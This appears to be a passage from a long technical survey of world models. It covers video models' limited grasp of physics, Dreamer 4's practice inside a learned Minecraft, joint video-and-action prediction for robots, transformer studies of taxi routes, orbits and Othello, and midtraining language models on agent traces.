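A model can predict how a view changes without having learned the laws of motion. In *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model?*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) tested whether video models learn those laws. They used a program to generate simple videos of coloured shapes that moved at a constant speed, collided or fell along a curve. The models received the first few frames and had to generate the rest. Because the program determined exactly how each shape should move, the researchers could measure the error in its speed in the models' videos.

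When the test speeds and sizes fell within the range of the training videos, the predictions were almost perfect, and they improved with larger networks and more data. Outside that range, the errors were about ten times as large, and neither larger networks nor more data from the original range removed them.

Further experiments showed that instead of learning the rule that an object keeps its velocity, the models continued a test video in the manner of the training case it most resembled. In one experiment, every ball in the training videos moved fast. When given a slow ball, the model sped it up towards the speeds in the training videos. The researchers then added mirror images of those videos, so that the fast balls moved in both directions, and the model sometimes made a slow ball reverse direction.

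The models matched new objects to training examples by colour first, then size, then speed, and shape last. After training on red balls and blue squares, a model given a blue ball turned it into a blue square. Colour doesn't affect how an object moves, but it changes many pixels, and the training loss is computed from pixels.

Results were more encouraging for new combinations of familiar objects. Kang and colleagues made scenes that each contained four of eight kinds of object, which allows 70 combinations, and tested models on combinations held out of training. Models trained on six combinations produced physically abnormal videos 67% of the time, compared with 10% for models trained on 60. The variety of the training videos mattered here, much as the number of homes mattered for π0.5. Most situations in a kitchen are new combinations of familiar things, so a robot may need this ability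 more often than it needs to extrapolate to unfamiliar speeds.

These were small models trained on toy videos, but a later test used real events and commercial systems. Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generative Video Models Understand Physical Principles?*, filmed 66 situations, such as a ball rolling into a row of dominoes or paint spreading on glass. Models received the beginning of each clip and generated the next five seconds, and the researchers compared where, when and how much things moved in the generated and real footage. They filmed each event twice and scored the models on a scale where 100 is the agreement between the two takes. No model reached 30. OpenAI's Sora made the videos hardest to distinguish from real footage but had the lowest score. The tested systems all date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are of little use for judging today's best. The more durable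 result is that realism was not linked to physical accuracy, so a convincing demonstration is poor evidence of accurate prediction.

That caution applies to Genie 4. The Indian Express reports Google DeepMind's claim that the model accurately simulates aerodynamics and collisions, but Mynavi News lists complex physical interactions among the remaining problems. Google DeepMind itself says that objects can shift or drift as a simulation continues. In robotics, *Should we predict pixels for world models in robotics?* (Majumdar, 2026) found early in the year that every video model still made the same mistakes. Objects duplicated themselves, vanished or changed shape, often after being briefly hidden, and quality declined after 20 to 30 seconds at most.

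Peike Li argues that most disputes about world models are about whether a model must get the world right to get the output right, and answers "not automatically". Kang and colleagues' experiments support that answer, and so do networks that predict the positions of planets without learning the law that governs them. But a policy does not always need a model that has learned the law. If the policy will meet only speeds that the recordings cover, a model that is accurate within that range may be enough to practise in.

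### Practice inside a learned Minecraft

Dreamer 4 turns prediction into action in just this way. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, wanted an agent that could find diamonds in Minecraft after learning only from recordings, without ever playing the real game during training. They used about 2,500 hours of contractors' play from the VPT project, with the true key presses and mouse movements. Training has three stages:

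1. A network learns to predict the next frames from the earlier frames and actions, by a form of denoising.
2. The same network learns to predict the player's actions for a given task, which is behaviour cloning, and to predict when a reward is due, such as for collecting a log.
3. The policy practises inside the model. It starts from a recorded situation and chooses actions. The world model generates what happens next, and the reward predictor scores it. RL then makes the actions that led to higher predicted rewards more likely, with a penalty for straying too far from the cloned policy.

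The researchers then put the agent into the real game for an hour at a time. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of episodes and an iron pickaxe in 29%, and it found a diamond in 0.7%. Finding a diamond can take more than 20,000 actions. The researchers describe the agent as the first to find diamonds after learning from recordings alone.

Hafner and colleagues also trained several policies by behaviour cloning on the same recordings. The policy that started from an untrained network did worst. The one that started from Gemma 3, a Google model pretrained on text and images, did better, and the one that started from Dreamer 4's world model did better still, without using any reward. The full method, which includes practice inside the world model, did best and reached its goals sooner.

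This is one of the closest comparisons between prediction and reward, because every policy learned from the same record of play. Cloning copied what the players had done, while RL inside the model let the agent try other things and favoured whatever worked. The gain supports the objective explanation, although practice, as in any RL, also adds the agent's own mistakes to the data. The agent still relied on prediction, since it learned the rules of its practice world, and even the reward signal, by predicting recordings.

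Both kinds of pretraining improved the cloned policies, but predicting Minecraft video helped more than training on a large amount of web text and images. This is relevant to Karpathy's view that agents need language pretraining first. However, the result may reflect how close the data was to the task, since Gemma 3's training was general and the world model's was specific to Minecraft. It does show that learning to predict what a player will see can improve a policy that learns only to copy the player.

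The method also needed few action labels. When Hafner and colleagues removed the labels from all but 100 hours of the recordings, the world model kept most of its accuracy at predicting the effects of actions. It learned from unlabelled video how Minecraft looks and changes, and needed labels mainly to connect those changes to key presses. VPT used an inverse dynamics model to label web video with actions, but a world model may not need most of those labels.

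An agent that practises inside a video model can learn the model's errors. If the model wrongly predicted that digging up dirt yields iron, RL would teach the agent to dig up dirt, and the mistake would become apparent only in the real game. Penalising departures from the cloned policy limits this problem by keeping the agent near situations that the recordings cover, but it also limits how far the agent can improve on the players. Majumdar reports a more cautious use in robotics, where developers compare finished policies in a video model instead of the real world. Errors in the model then distort the policies' scores but don't affect their training.

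### Predicting the video and the action together

Another way to turn prediction into action is to have a network predict both the future frames and the actions that lead to them. Researchers call such a system a *world action model*. Zhu explains the idea with the joint probability of an action and what follows it. For a history h, an action a and a next observation o′, the rules of probability allow two ways of writing it:

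p(a, o′ | h) = p(a | h) × p(o′ | h, a) = p(o′ | h) × p(a | h, o′)

The first version is a policy times a world model, and the second is a plain video predictor times an inverse dynamics model. In the second, the system predicts what will happen next and then infers which action would cause it.

When their predictions are perfect, the two versions describe the same behaviour, as Morin and colleagues showed for policies built from a video model and an inverse dynamics model. So even a perfect world action model copies its demonstrators, including their mistakes, and adding video to the prediction doesn't give it a goal.

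Its advantage has to come from learning more from the available data. Robot recordings with motor commands are scarce, and a policy can learn p(a | h) only from those. In the second version, any video helps train the first factor, including films of people cooking. Only the inverse dynamics model needs recordings with motor commands, and inferring an action after seeing its result is easier than predicting it from h alone. Majumdar also favors video models as a starting point because networks pretrained on captions and images have had no explicit training in predicting the future, which he thinks makes them unreliable about the detailed physical consequences of an action.

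*Disentangled Robot Learning via Separate Forward and Inverse Dynamics Pretraining* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents DeFI, a system that keeps the two factors in separate networks until a final stage. Its video predictor learns from videos of people and robots, and its inverse dynamics model learns from similar videos without action labels. The inverse dynamics model receives two frames about a second apart and summarises the change between them with a few entries from a fixed list. A decoder then uses the summary to predict what the later frame contains. The summary serves as a provisional "action", and a third network, trained on a small amount of robot data, translates it into motor commands.

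DeFI runs a single denoising step instead of generating the full video, then passes on the network's internal features, because the later steps mostly add visual detail that the robot does not need. On CALVIN, a simulated test in which a robot receives five instructions in a row in an unfamiliar setting, it completed an average of 4.51, more than OpenVLA and π0, which go directly from images and words to actions. It also succeeded in 81.3% of trials with a real arm. But several earlier systems that predict video had already done well on CALVIN, and DeFI's reported lead over previous methods was at most 4.2%. The researchers also reran some of the rival policies themselves.

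DreamZero, from Nvidia, predicts video and actions with one network. Ye and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, took a 14-billion-parameter video generator and trained it further on varied robot recordings to denoise upcoming frames and the matching motor commands together. After the robot executes a few commands, real camera frames replace the predicted ones in the model's history. Errors in the predicted video therefore have little time to accumulate, unlike in Genie 3, where nothing corrects them. After extensive speed optimization, the network runs about seven times per second.

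In tests on real robots with new tasks and surroundings, DreamZero did more than twice as well as the best policies built on language-and-image models. Adding 10 to 20 minutes of video of people or other robots at work, without motor commands, improved its performance on unseen tasks by more than 40% in relative terms. An ordinary vision-language-action model cannot use such video directly, because its loss has no term for video frames. DreamZero also adapted to a different robot after 30 minutes of unstructured play data.

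These are the developers' own results, and the comparison changes two things at once. DreamZero began with pretraining on video, while its rivals began with text and images, and it predicts frames as well as actions. Either difference could explain the gain. Both change what the model is trained to predict, and the method uses no reward. So for movements in unfamiliar places, a better choice of what to predict produced much of the improvement that a defender of the objective explanation might have expected only from RL. DreamZero has not been shown to outperform its demonstrators, a goal for which Dreamer 4 and RECAP both used reward.

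Predicting every pixel may also be the wrong target for longer tasks. A loss that counts every pixel can give more weight to the leaves outside a window than to the few pixels that show whether a gripper is holding a cup. Majumdar describes an alternative, long advocated by Yann LeCun, in which a network predicts only some features of the future scene. Deciding which features is difficult, because a network trained only to make its features predictable can output a constant, which is perfectly predictable but useless. Majumdar expects video models to dominate robotics for another two or three years, since they have a clear training target and large commercial backers. Over about five years, he would bet on feature prediction becoming a critical component, once robots have mastered basic manipulation and have to plan more than a few seconds ahead.

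## Planet orbits and taxi routes: accurate prediction without the underlying structure

It is hard to say exactly what a video model has failed to learn about a kitchen, because nobody can write down all the rules that govern one. Researchers do know all the rules for street maps, board games and simulated planets, so they can compare a network trained on records of one of these systems with the system itself. The records contain no text, and a list of a taxi's turns or a game's moves is enough to determine where the taxi or the pieces are.

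### Directions without a map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers from scratch to predict the next token in sequences describing taxi rides in Manhattan. The city's data gave only the pickup and drop-off points, so the researchers generated the routes on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each sequence lists the origin and destination, then the directions taken, such as north or southwest. One transformer learned from the shortest routes, another from noisy shortest routes (the shortest after small random changes to the street lengths), and a third from random walks.

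The networks did well on new pairs of origins and destinations. Between 96% and 99% of their routes were valid, and 97% of the routes from the network trained on shortest routes were the shortest possible. At nearly every step, the most probable next turn was legal.

Legal turns are a weak test, though. Vafa and colleagues describe a version of Connect-4 with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players drop discs until the board is full. A program that ignores the board and picks columns at random makes legal moves in over 99% of positions, because the columns are seldom full. They prove that a model has learned the rules if it always gets the set of legal next tokens exactly right, but a model that is almost always right may have learned very little.

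They therefore tested whether the networks treated equivalent situations alike. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, any continuation that is legal after one is legal after the other. The networks often accepted a continuation after one route and rejected the same continuation after the other. On a scale where a perfect map scores 1, the network trained on shortest routes scored 0.10, the one trained on noisy shortest routes 0.05, and the one trained on random walks 0.50.

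The researchers also drew the map implied by the random-walk network's routes. Their program used real streets wherever it could and added a false one only when a route required it. The resulting map had streets running in impossible directions and others that would have to pass over their neighbours. As a control, the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to Manhattan, so random errors do not explain the result.

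### What a detour tests

Vafa and colleagues then replaced some of the networks' turns with random legal ones, always leaving a possible way to the destination. The table gives the percentage of valid routes for each chance of a detour per turn:

| Training routes | No detours | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy shortest | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
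| Random walks | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |

The shortest routes in the training data average about 38 turns, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, roughly a third of rides would include at least one. About a third of the rides failed, which suggests that the network rarely recovered from even one detour.

Agents often face detours. When a command fails, a colleague changes a file or a web page moves, the agent has to find a new way to its goal from where it is. The network trained on shortest routes had seen only rides on which nothing went wrong, just as the cloned policy in the kart-racing game had seen nearly identical laps and learned little about recovering. Random walks, by contrast, include many wrong turns and the streets that lead on from them.

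The random-walk network was also larger than the one trained on shortest routes and had 39 times as many training tokens. But the network trained on noisy shortest routes was as large as the random-walk network and had 14 times as many tokens as the shortest-route network, and it handled detours no better than the shortest-route network did. The variety of routes therefore probably mattered more than network size or the amount of training data.

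These results partly support Alaswad and colleagues' claim that next-token training does not enforce a consistent picture of the world. Two of the three networks failed to learn a consistent picture even though the routes were unambiguous. But training on random walks with the same loss gave much better results, so the choice of routes strongly affected how much structure the networks learned.

### Orbits without gravity

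In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between two bodies,

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that predicts orbits also learns something like Newton's law.

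They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems, again by next-token prediction. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. Even 100 steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planets hadn't moved.

To find out what the network had learned, the researchers used a method they call an *inductive bias probe*. They fine-tune the network on a small dataset in which every answer depends only on the true state of the world, and then see how it extrapolates to other inputs. They repeat this with many different datasets. For a board game, they might give each board position a random label of 0 or 1. A network that has learned to represent games by their board positions should give the same label to two orders of moves that lead to the same board. This gives two scores:

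- respecting state = P(m(x) = m(x′) | same state)
- distinguishing state = 1 − P(m(x) = m(x′) | different states)

where m(x) is the fine-tuned network's answer for the sequence x. Both scores are necessary, because a network that gives the same answer to everything respects state perfectly but distinguishes nothing.

For orbits, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, and the answers are continuous numbers. The researchers compared the network's extrapolations with those of a simple model given the state directly. The network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for nearly identical ones.

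They also fine-tuned the network to predict the force on each planet. For our solar system, they gave it 1% of the true forces, and it predicted the rest poorly. They then used *symbolic regression*, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, on the network's force predictions for five samples of other solar systems. The search returned five different formulas. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't include distance. When they ran the search on predictions from a simple model that received the true state, it found Newton's law all five times.

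The network does not necessarily follow these formulas, since the search will return some formula for any set of bad predictions. The comparison is also a little uneven, because the simple model received each planet's mass directly. The network can't infer the mass from the positions, since a planet's mass barely affects its own orbit. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two force values from each test system in the training data, as only the distance changes the size of the force within a system. The network also failed in a variant with pairs of bodies whose masses came from the same range. Accurate prediction of orbits evidently did not prepare it to learn about forces from a little data.

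Training on text did not solve the problem either. The researchers gave three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's position at 450 times and the force on it at ten of those times, without saying that the latter numbers were forces. Most of the models' predictions for the other times were poor, although their training text must have included Newton's law many times. The test was small, with five solar systems and no fine-tuning.

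### Boards and maps inside networks

Experiments with the board game Othello, however, seem to show that a network can learn the underlying structure from prediction. Two players place discs on an 8 × 8 board, and a transcript lists only the square chosen at each move. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a GPT network to continue such transcripts with legal moves. They then trained *probes*, small classifiers that try to read information from a network's internal activations, and found that the probes could recover the state of the board. A probe may find information that the network never uses, so they also edited the network's internal representation of the board, and in some situations its moves changed to match.

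Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network's representation of the board was simpler than it had seemed. It marked each square as the current player's, the opponent's or empty, rather than black, white or empty. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and concluded that all of them learned the layout of the board.

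The choice of training games helps explain why some networks learn so much more than others. In the taxi study, Vafa and colleagues also compared two Othello networks, one trained on championship games and the other on synthetic games. The two scored about equally on probes and legal-move tests. But when unexpected moves were forced, the synthetic-game network continued almost perfectly, while the championship network failed immediately. As with the taxis, training on expert records prepared the network poorly for what happens after an unusual move.

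Results also depend on the kind of test. In the orbit study, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned Othello networks to output the whole board. The networks often got the board wrong but still had exactly the right set of legal moves, which is all the training task requires. On the inductive bias probe, a transformer trained on Othello did no better than an untrained one. Yet its training helped a great deal with new tasks that depend on the board. When fine-tuned to tell which colour had more discs, it was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the untrained network. A network can therefore score low on the inductive bias probe and still have learned something useful about the board.

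In *World Modeling in Transformers*, a more recent study, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found an accurate street map inside the random-walk network, which changes the interpretation of the taxi results. For 99.6% of intersections, they could identify the taxi's current intersection from the network's activations at least 90% of the time. When they changed the network's internal position to a different intersection, its next turn suited the new position in 93% of 200 test cases.

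The network's main problem was losing track of which intersection it had reached. It stores more than 4,500 intersections in a few hundred dimensions, so their codes overlap, and the code for a wrong intersection can become the most active when the signal for the right one weakens. The signal was especially weak late in a ride when the destination was still far away. Such cases made up 0.1% of the positions in the training data but 5.4% of those in the test used to draw the map. When Beckmann and colleagues kept strengthening the signal for the correct intersection, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and success with detours rose from 63.1% to 71.9%.

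So an incoherent map drawn from a network's routes does not prove that its internal map is incoherent, but this defence applies only to the random-walk network. In the networks trained on shortest and noisy shortest routes, Beckmann and colleagues could identify fewer than a fifth of intersections that reliably. After comparing several networks, they concluded that the data mattered most, though architecture and the training objective also had an effect.

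Changing what the network predicts can help without any reward. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained networks on the same random walks, but added a loss for predicting the network's own next internal state from its current state and the next token. This encourages the network to keep a summary of where it is rather than rely on looking up scattered facts in its history. With detours at 75% of turns, 95% of routes were valid, compared with 85% for ordinary next-token training. Networks trained with the added loss also solved the path-star task almost perfectly, while ordinary next-token training fails on it.

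Predicting several future tokens at once also raised the taxi result to 95%, but it can teach a model false connections, as Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) show in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*. In a small example, the only routes were A → C → E and B → D → E. Because C and D both lead to E, training to predict two steps ahead strengthened a link from A to D, which never occurred in the data. To remedy this, they also train the predictions to match the network's actual later states.

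### From ellipses to forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute the orbit network's failure to how its data was encoded and how far back its input went. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made each bin a separate token. Each token starts with a random list of numbers, its *embedding*, so the network has to learn from the data that bin 3,500 is closer to bin 3,501 than to bin 12.

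Liu and colleagues searched the trained network's embeddings for a direction along which the tokens lined up by position, and the best match had an R² of only about 0.86. In the embeddings, a circular orbit became four fuzzy clusters. A network with such a poor map of space can't reliably calculate the distances that Newton's law of gravity depends on.

In smaller experiments with simple waves, the error in the learned map followed

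1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of bins and D is the amount of training data. Doubling the number of bins therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good. Using fewer bins helps, but with too few the positions themselves become imprecise.

The alternative is to give the network continuous coordinates, so that it doesn't have to learn which positions are close together. This replaces the cross-entropy loss used for tokens with squared error. The form of the loss changes, but the aim is still to predict the next position. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that it worked less well than tokens. Liu and colleagues found that small errors accumulated as the network continued from its own output, often sending the planet into the sun or off to infinity. They fixed this by adding noise to the positions the network reads during training:

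L = Σ_i ‖r_{i+1} − f(r_i + σε_i, …, r_0 + σε_0)‖²

where r_i is the true position at step i, f is the network's prediction, ε_i is random noise and σ sets its strength. The target has no noise, so the network learns to continue correctly from slightly wrong positions, much as Diffusion Forcing does for video. With the noise and the number of bins both tuned, regression beat tokens at every dataset size. Without noise, it could lose to tokens on large datasets, which may explain the earlier result.

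Even then, a network that could read 100 positions did not represent force precisely. So Liu and colleagues limited its attention to the last two positions. In Newtonian mechanics, these are enough for a good estimate of the next one if the time step Δt is short:

r_{t+1} ≈ 2r_t − r_{t−1} + a(r_t)Δt²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line. The last adds the acceleration a caused by gravity, so a network with only two positions has to calculate something equivalent to the force. Linear probes gave these values of R²:

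| Positions the network can read | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

With the long window, the network fitted an ellipse to the earlier positions and continued the curve. It also predicted more accurately, because a prediction based on many positions is less sensitive to noise than one based on two. A developer choosing the network with the lowest prediction error would have picked the one that represented force less well.

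Liu and colleagues solved an easier problem than the one Vafa and colleagues set. Each of their systems had one planet, and the star's mass was always the same. In Vafa and colleagues' data it varied, so two positions aren't enough to work out how strongly the star pulls, and a network would need to see more of the orbit. Linear probes also show only that force can be read from the network, not that the network uses force to make its predictions. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that represents forces would handle unfamiliar orbits better.

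### A third explanation

Liu and colleagues trained every network on orbits to predict the next position. They varied the encoding of the positions, the noise in the inputs and the length of the attention window, and these choices determined whether a network represented forces or ellipses. Encoding and architecture are therefore a third possible reason for a model's weakness, alongside its data and its objective.

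Comparisons between types of data usually vary these choices too. Text is already divided into words, but a developer has to decide how to divide an image, a joint angle or a mouse movement, as Standard Intelligence did with FDM-1's 49 bins. A chess network has to reconstruct the board if it is given a list of moves, but not if it is given the current position. Levine's comparison of language models with video models has this problem, because the two generally differ in encoding and length of history as well as in content.

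No single context length suits every task. A network with a window of two positions learned to represent forces, but that window would be too short for Algorithm Distillation, which needs several episodes in context to learn from its own attempts. A programming agent also needs enough context to track which fixes have failed. A fair comparison between text and recorded actions would tune the encoding and context length separately for each, as Liu and colleagues tuned the bins and the noise before comparing tokens with regression.

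## Language models trained on records of agents at work

Records of language-model agents are already text, so they largely avoid the problem of choosing an encoding. A developer can add them to a language model's training data without changing the network, the tokens or the loss. Training on them is therefore the most direct test of the data explanation.

### What an agent trace contains

An *agent trace* is a text record of an agent's instructions, tool calls, tool responses and corrections during a task. Suppose the owner of an online shop reports that the checkout applies a discount twice. The trace begins with this report and a list of the tools the agent may use. The agent searches the code for "discount", and the search tool returns two file names. The agent opens the first file, removes a line that looks redundant and runs the tests. Three tests fail, and the error messages show that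 another page needs that line. The agent restores it, opens the second file, deletes a duplicate call and runs the tests again, and they pass.

The public repository would show one deleted line and perhaps the message "Fix double discount". *daVinci-Dev* (2026), a study of how to train software agents, identifies this gap as the main obstacle to training them on ordinary code.

Developers can use traces at two stages. *Midtraining* is a large stage of next-token prediction between general pretraining and the final tuning, often on hundreds of billions of tokens. Supervised fine-tuning comes later and uses the same kind of loss on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples. In either stage, the developer decides which tokens count:

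L = −Σ_t m_t log p(x_t | x_<t)

Here m_t is 1 for a token the model must learn to predict and 0 for any other. Setting m_t to 0 for the tool responses is called *masking*. The model still reads these responses, including error messages, but it learns to predict only the agent's reasoning and commands, so it learns a policy. Without masking, it also learns a world model, because it must predict the tool responses too.

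### The same training with and without traces

*Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2026) tests the effect of training on agent traces. The researchers say that pretraining corpora usually contain almost no agent interactions. Whole repositories and long commit histories also fit poorly into pretraining sequences, which are typically 4,000 to 8,000 tokens long, so the researchers midtrained on sequences of 256,000 tokens.

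Most of their midtraining data came from ordinary software work. In the largest run, pull requests (proposed code changes, with any linked issues) made up 41% of the tokens, whole repositories 20%, and text repeated from pretraining another 20%. Over a million agent traces, containing 30 million tool calls, made up 10%. Many of the traces were short. In an early snapshot, 17% contained only one agent turn, and about a third contained more than 20.

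The researchers made three versions of Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, a model with 30 billion parameters. One had no midtraining. The other two were each midtrained on 100 billion tokens, one with the full mixture and one with the traces left out. All three then received identical fine-tuning. The table shows the percentage of tasks each version solved on the first attempt. SWE-bench Verified has 500 reported problems in real software, SWE-bench Multilingual has 300 more in various programming languages, and Terminal-Bench has 89 command-line tasks.

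| Fine-tuning | Midtraining | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 billion tokens | None | 57.1 | 48.6 | 22.1 |
| 33 billion tokens | No traces | 56.1 | 48.4 | 19.8 |
| 33 billion tokens | With traces | 57.9 | 56.8 | 20.1 |
| 100 billion tokens | None | 59.7 | 55.9 | 22.9 |
| 100 billion tokens | No traces | 60.5 | 57.1 | 18.5 |
| 100 billion tokens | With traces | 63.5 | 59.6 | 25.1 |

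After the longer fine-tuning, the version with traces beat the version without them by 3.0, 2.5 and 6.6 points. Both had trained on the same number of tokens, so extra training can't explain the difference. Ordinary software data alone added less than a point on SWE-bench Verified and lowered the Terminal-Bench score.

The effects are small, and each comparison is a single training run. Singhal and colleagues warn that differences of one or two points may be noise, especially on Terminal-Bench. Traces made almost no difference on that benchmark after the shorter fine-tuning, so the 6.6-point difference is less convincing than it looks.

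The experiment also can't show how a language model would perform without any traces, because all three versions were fine-tuned on them. That stage used about 430,000 traces, most of them generated by another language model, GLM-5.2. Singhal and colleagues kept traces to 10–15% of the midtraining mixture, so 100 billion tokens of midtraining would have included 10 to 15 billion tokens of traces. The longer fine-tuning then added about 100 billion tokens of similar material. The 3.0-point gap is therefore between a model trained on many traces and one trained on slightly more, some of them earlier in training. Removing traces entirely could have a much larger effect.

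### Unfamiliar tools

Traces made a bigger difference when the researchers changed the *harness*, the program that gives the model its instructions and tools and carries out its commands. The scores above for SWE-bench come from a harness called OpenHands. The researchers ran the three fully fine-tuned versions on SWE-bench Verified in five others:

| Harness | No midtraining | No traces | With traces |
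|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 59.7 | 60.5 | 63.5 |
| OpenCode | 52.0 | 50.1 | 63.1 |
| Codex | 42.1 | 45.9 | 61.1 |
| Claude Code | 46.0 | 50.7 | 60.9 |
| Pi | 45.7 | 48.8 | 59.9 |
| Hermes | 43.3 | 43.3 | 50.0 |
| Average | 48.1 | 49.9 | 59.8 |

Traces account for almost 10 points of the average gain of 11.6. The tasks were the same in every harness, so the models without traces must often have failed because of unfamiliar tools rather than the bugs themselves. Language models' chess scores similarly depended on the format of the test.

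The traces came from more than ten harnesses, which may have taught the model to adapt to new ones. The model improved on Pi and Hermes, and the early snapshot has no category for either, though some traces had no identified harness and could have come from them. Singhal and colleagues did not train a model on traces from a single harness, so they can't separate the effect of variety from the effect of adding traces.

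A further difficulty for the data explanation is that adding the traces changed at least three things at once. The model saw actions with their results, practised the chat format it would later use, which the researchers had applied only to the traces, and imitated reasoning written by more capable models. A control with the same format and the same teacher models, but without tool responses, would show how much the results of actions contribute.

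Singhal and colleagues then trained for longer on the full mixture. After 500 billion tokens and full fine-tuning, the smaller model gained 3.8 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.0 on SWE-bench Multilingual. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of tasks, the share of attempts that failed because they filled the model's context fell from 4.1% to 0.6%. Training a larger model, with 120 billion parameters, on 280 billion tokens raised its score on DeepSWE, a test of long programming tasks, from 11.7% to 15.7%, but its scores on SWE-bench Multilingual and Pro fell slightly. These runs compared the full mixture with no midtraining, so they don't isolate the effect of traces.

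### Following a file through its edits

One part of the NVIDIA mixture tests the claim by Alaswad and colleagues that the next-token loss is poorly suited to learning how a state changes. Each document in this part begins with a file's original text, continues with every real change to it in order, and ends with its final text. To predict the final text, a model has to apply the changes one by one.

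They then gave models the edit histories of 198 files and asked for the final versions. Of two models each trained for 10 billion tokens, the one with no edit histories in its data reproduced 1.3% of the files exactly, while the one with edit data in half its mixture reproduced 29.8%. Both were trained by next-token prediction, so a model trained this way can learn to track a changing state when its training text records the changes. Files are an easy case because the edit history contains everything needed to work out the final version.

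But better tracking did not reliably make a model a better agent. Singhal and colleagues tried using this test and several others to predict how well a model would do after fine-tuning, and none was accurate enough to guide their choice of data.

### Three more training recipes

Other developers have reported gains from similar stages, but with less direct controls. At Alibaba, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Agents via Continual Pre-training*, built AgentFounder, an agent that researches questions on the web. They took a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and trained it on about 300 billion further tokens, mostly synthetic agent data. They then fine-tuned both this model and the original on three different sets of examples. Each cell gives the score of the original model, then that of the model with the extra stage:

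| Fine-tuning set | BrowseComp, English | BrowseComp, Chinese | GAIA | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 26.9 → 31.4 | 29.8 → 35.6 | 67.0 → 72.8 | 23.5 → 30.4 |
| B | 28.6 → 39.9 | 35.6 → 43.3 | 71.8 → 72.8 | 27.0 → 31.5 |
| C | 24.5 → 38.8 | 36.7 → 44.3 | 68.9 → 71.8 | 27.9 → 28.9 |

The extra stage helped in all twelve cases, most on BrowseComp, which requires finding obscure facts online. But the original model was trained without this stage, so some of the gain may come from more training of any kind.

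A smaller experiment raises doubts about what the model learned from. Much of AgentFounder's data consists of a question, an analysis and a proposed first action, such as a search query. No program carries out the action, so the data is cheap to produce. Su and colleagues also built longer examples from records of real agent runs. At each step, they listed the agent's action among several alternatives, then stated which one it chose and what the result was. They ended each example by stating whether the whole attempt was correct, so the model learns to predict success as well as actions.

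Training on 50 billion tokens of the first kind raised the English BrowseComp score from 26.9 to 31.4, the Chinese score from 29.8 to 37.0 and the GAIA score from 67.0 to 72.8. Replacing part of this data with the longer examples left the English score unchanged, raised the Chinese score to 40.1 and lowered the GAIA score to 69.9, a drop of only about three questions out of 103. Most of the gain therefore came from text that contains plans and first moves but no response from the environment. This somewhat weakens the view that agents mainly lack records of feedback, although every version was also fine-tuned on complete traces.

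Tencent's *Youtu-LLM* (2025) describes a much smaller model, with about 2 billion parameters, which the company trained from scratch. The last stage before fine-tuning used 340 billion tokens, about 60% of them agent trajectories, broadly defined to include worked mathematics and rewritten chains of reasoning. The developers also trained a version without this stage and gave both versions the same later training. The stage raised the score from 12.4% to 17.7% on SWE-bench Verified and from 31.1% to 33.9% on GAIA, but lowered it from 59.3% to 58.0% on BFCL, which tests whether a model calls functions correctly.

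*Youtu-LLM* also addresses the old concern that cloning teaches too narrow a range of behaviour. In successful traces, another model proposes alternatives to the agent's code edits and test runs, and each alternative becomes a separate training example. The developers cut failed traces at the first edit or test and replace that step with a new action. Both methods add variety, but each example ends after the new action and a brief assessment, so it doesn't show the action's consequences.

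In *Kimi-Dev*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) midtrained a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on about 150 billion tokens. The data combined 70 billion tokens of code changes by people with 20 billion tokens of synthetic reasoning and agent interactions. They included the synthetic data four times, so it made up more than half of the total. After further training, they fine-tuned the model on 5,016 traces from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It then solved 48.6% of SWE-bench Verified as an agent, compared with 62.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

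### Predicting what the tool returns

Sutton wants an agent to predict what the world will do, which could include predicting tool responses. Singhal and colleagues tested whether this helps by midtraining two models for 100 billion tokens, one with the tool responses in the loss and one without. After identical fine-tuning, the model that also learned to predict the responses solved 27.5% of SWE-bench Verified, and the model that learned to predict only the agent's side solved 37.8%. Both scores are low because this experiment used an earlier version of the fine-tuning recipe.

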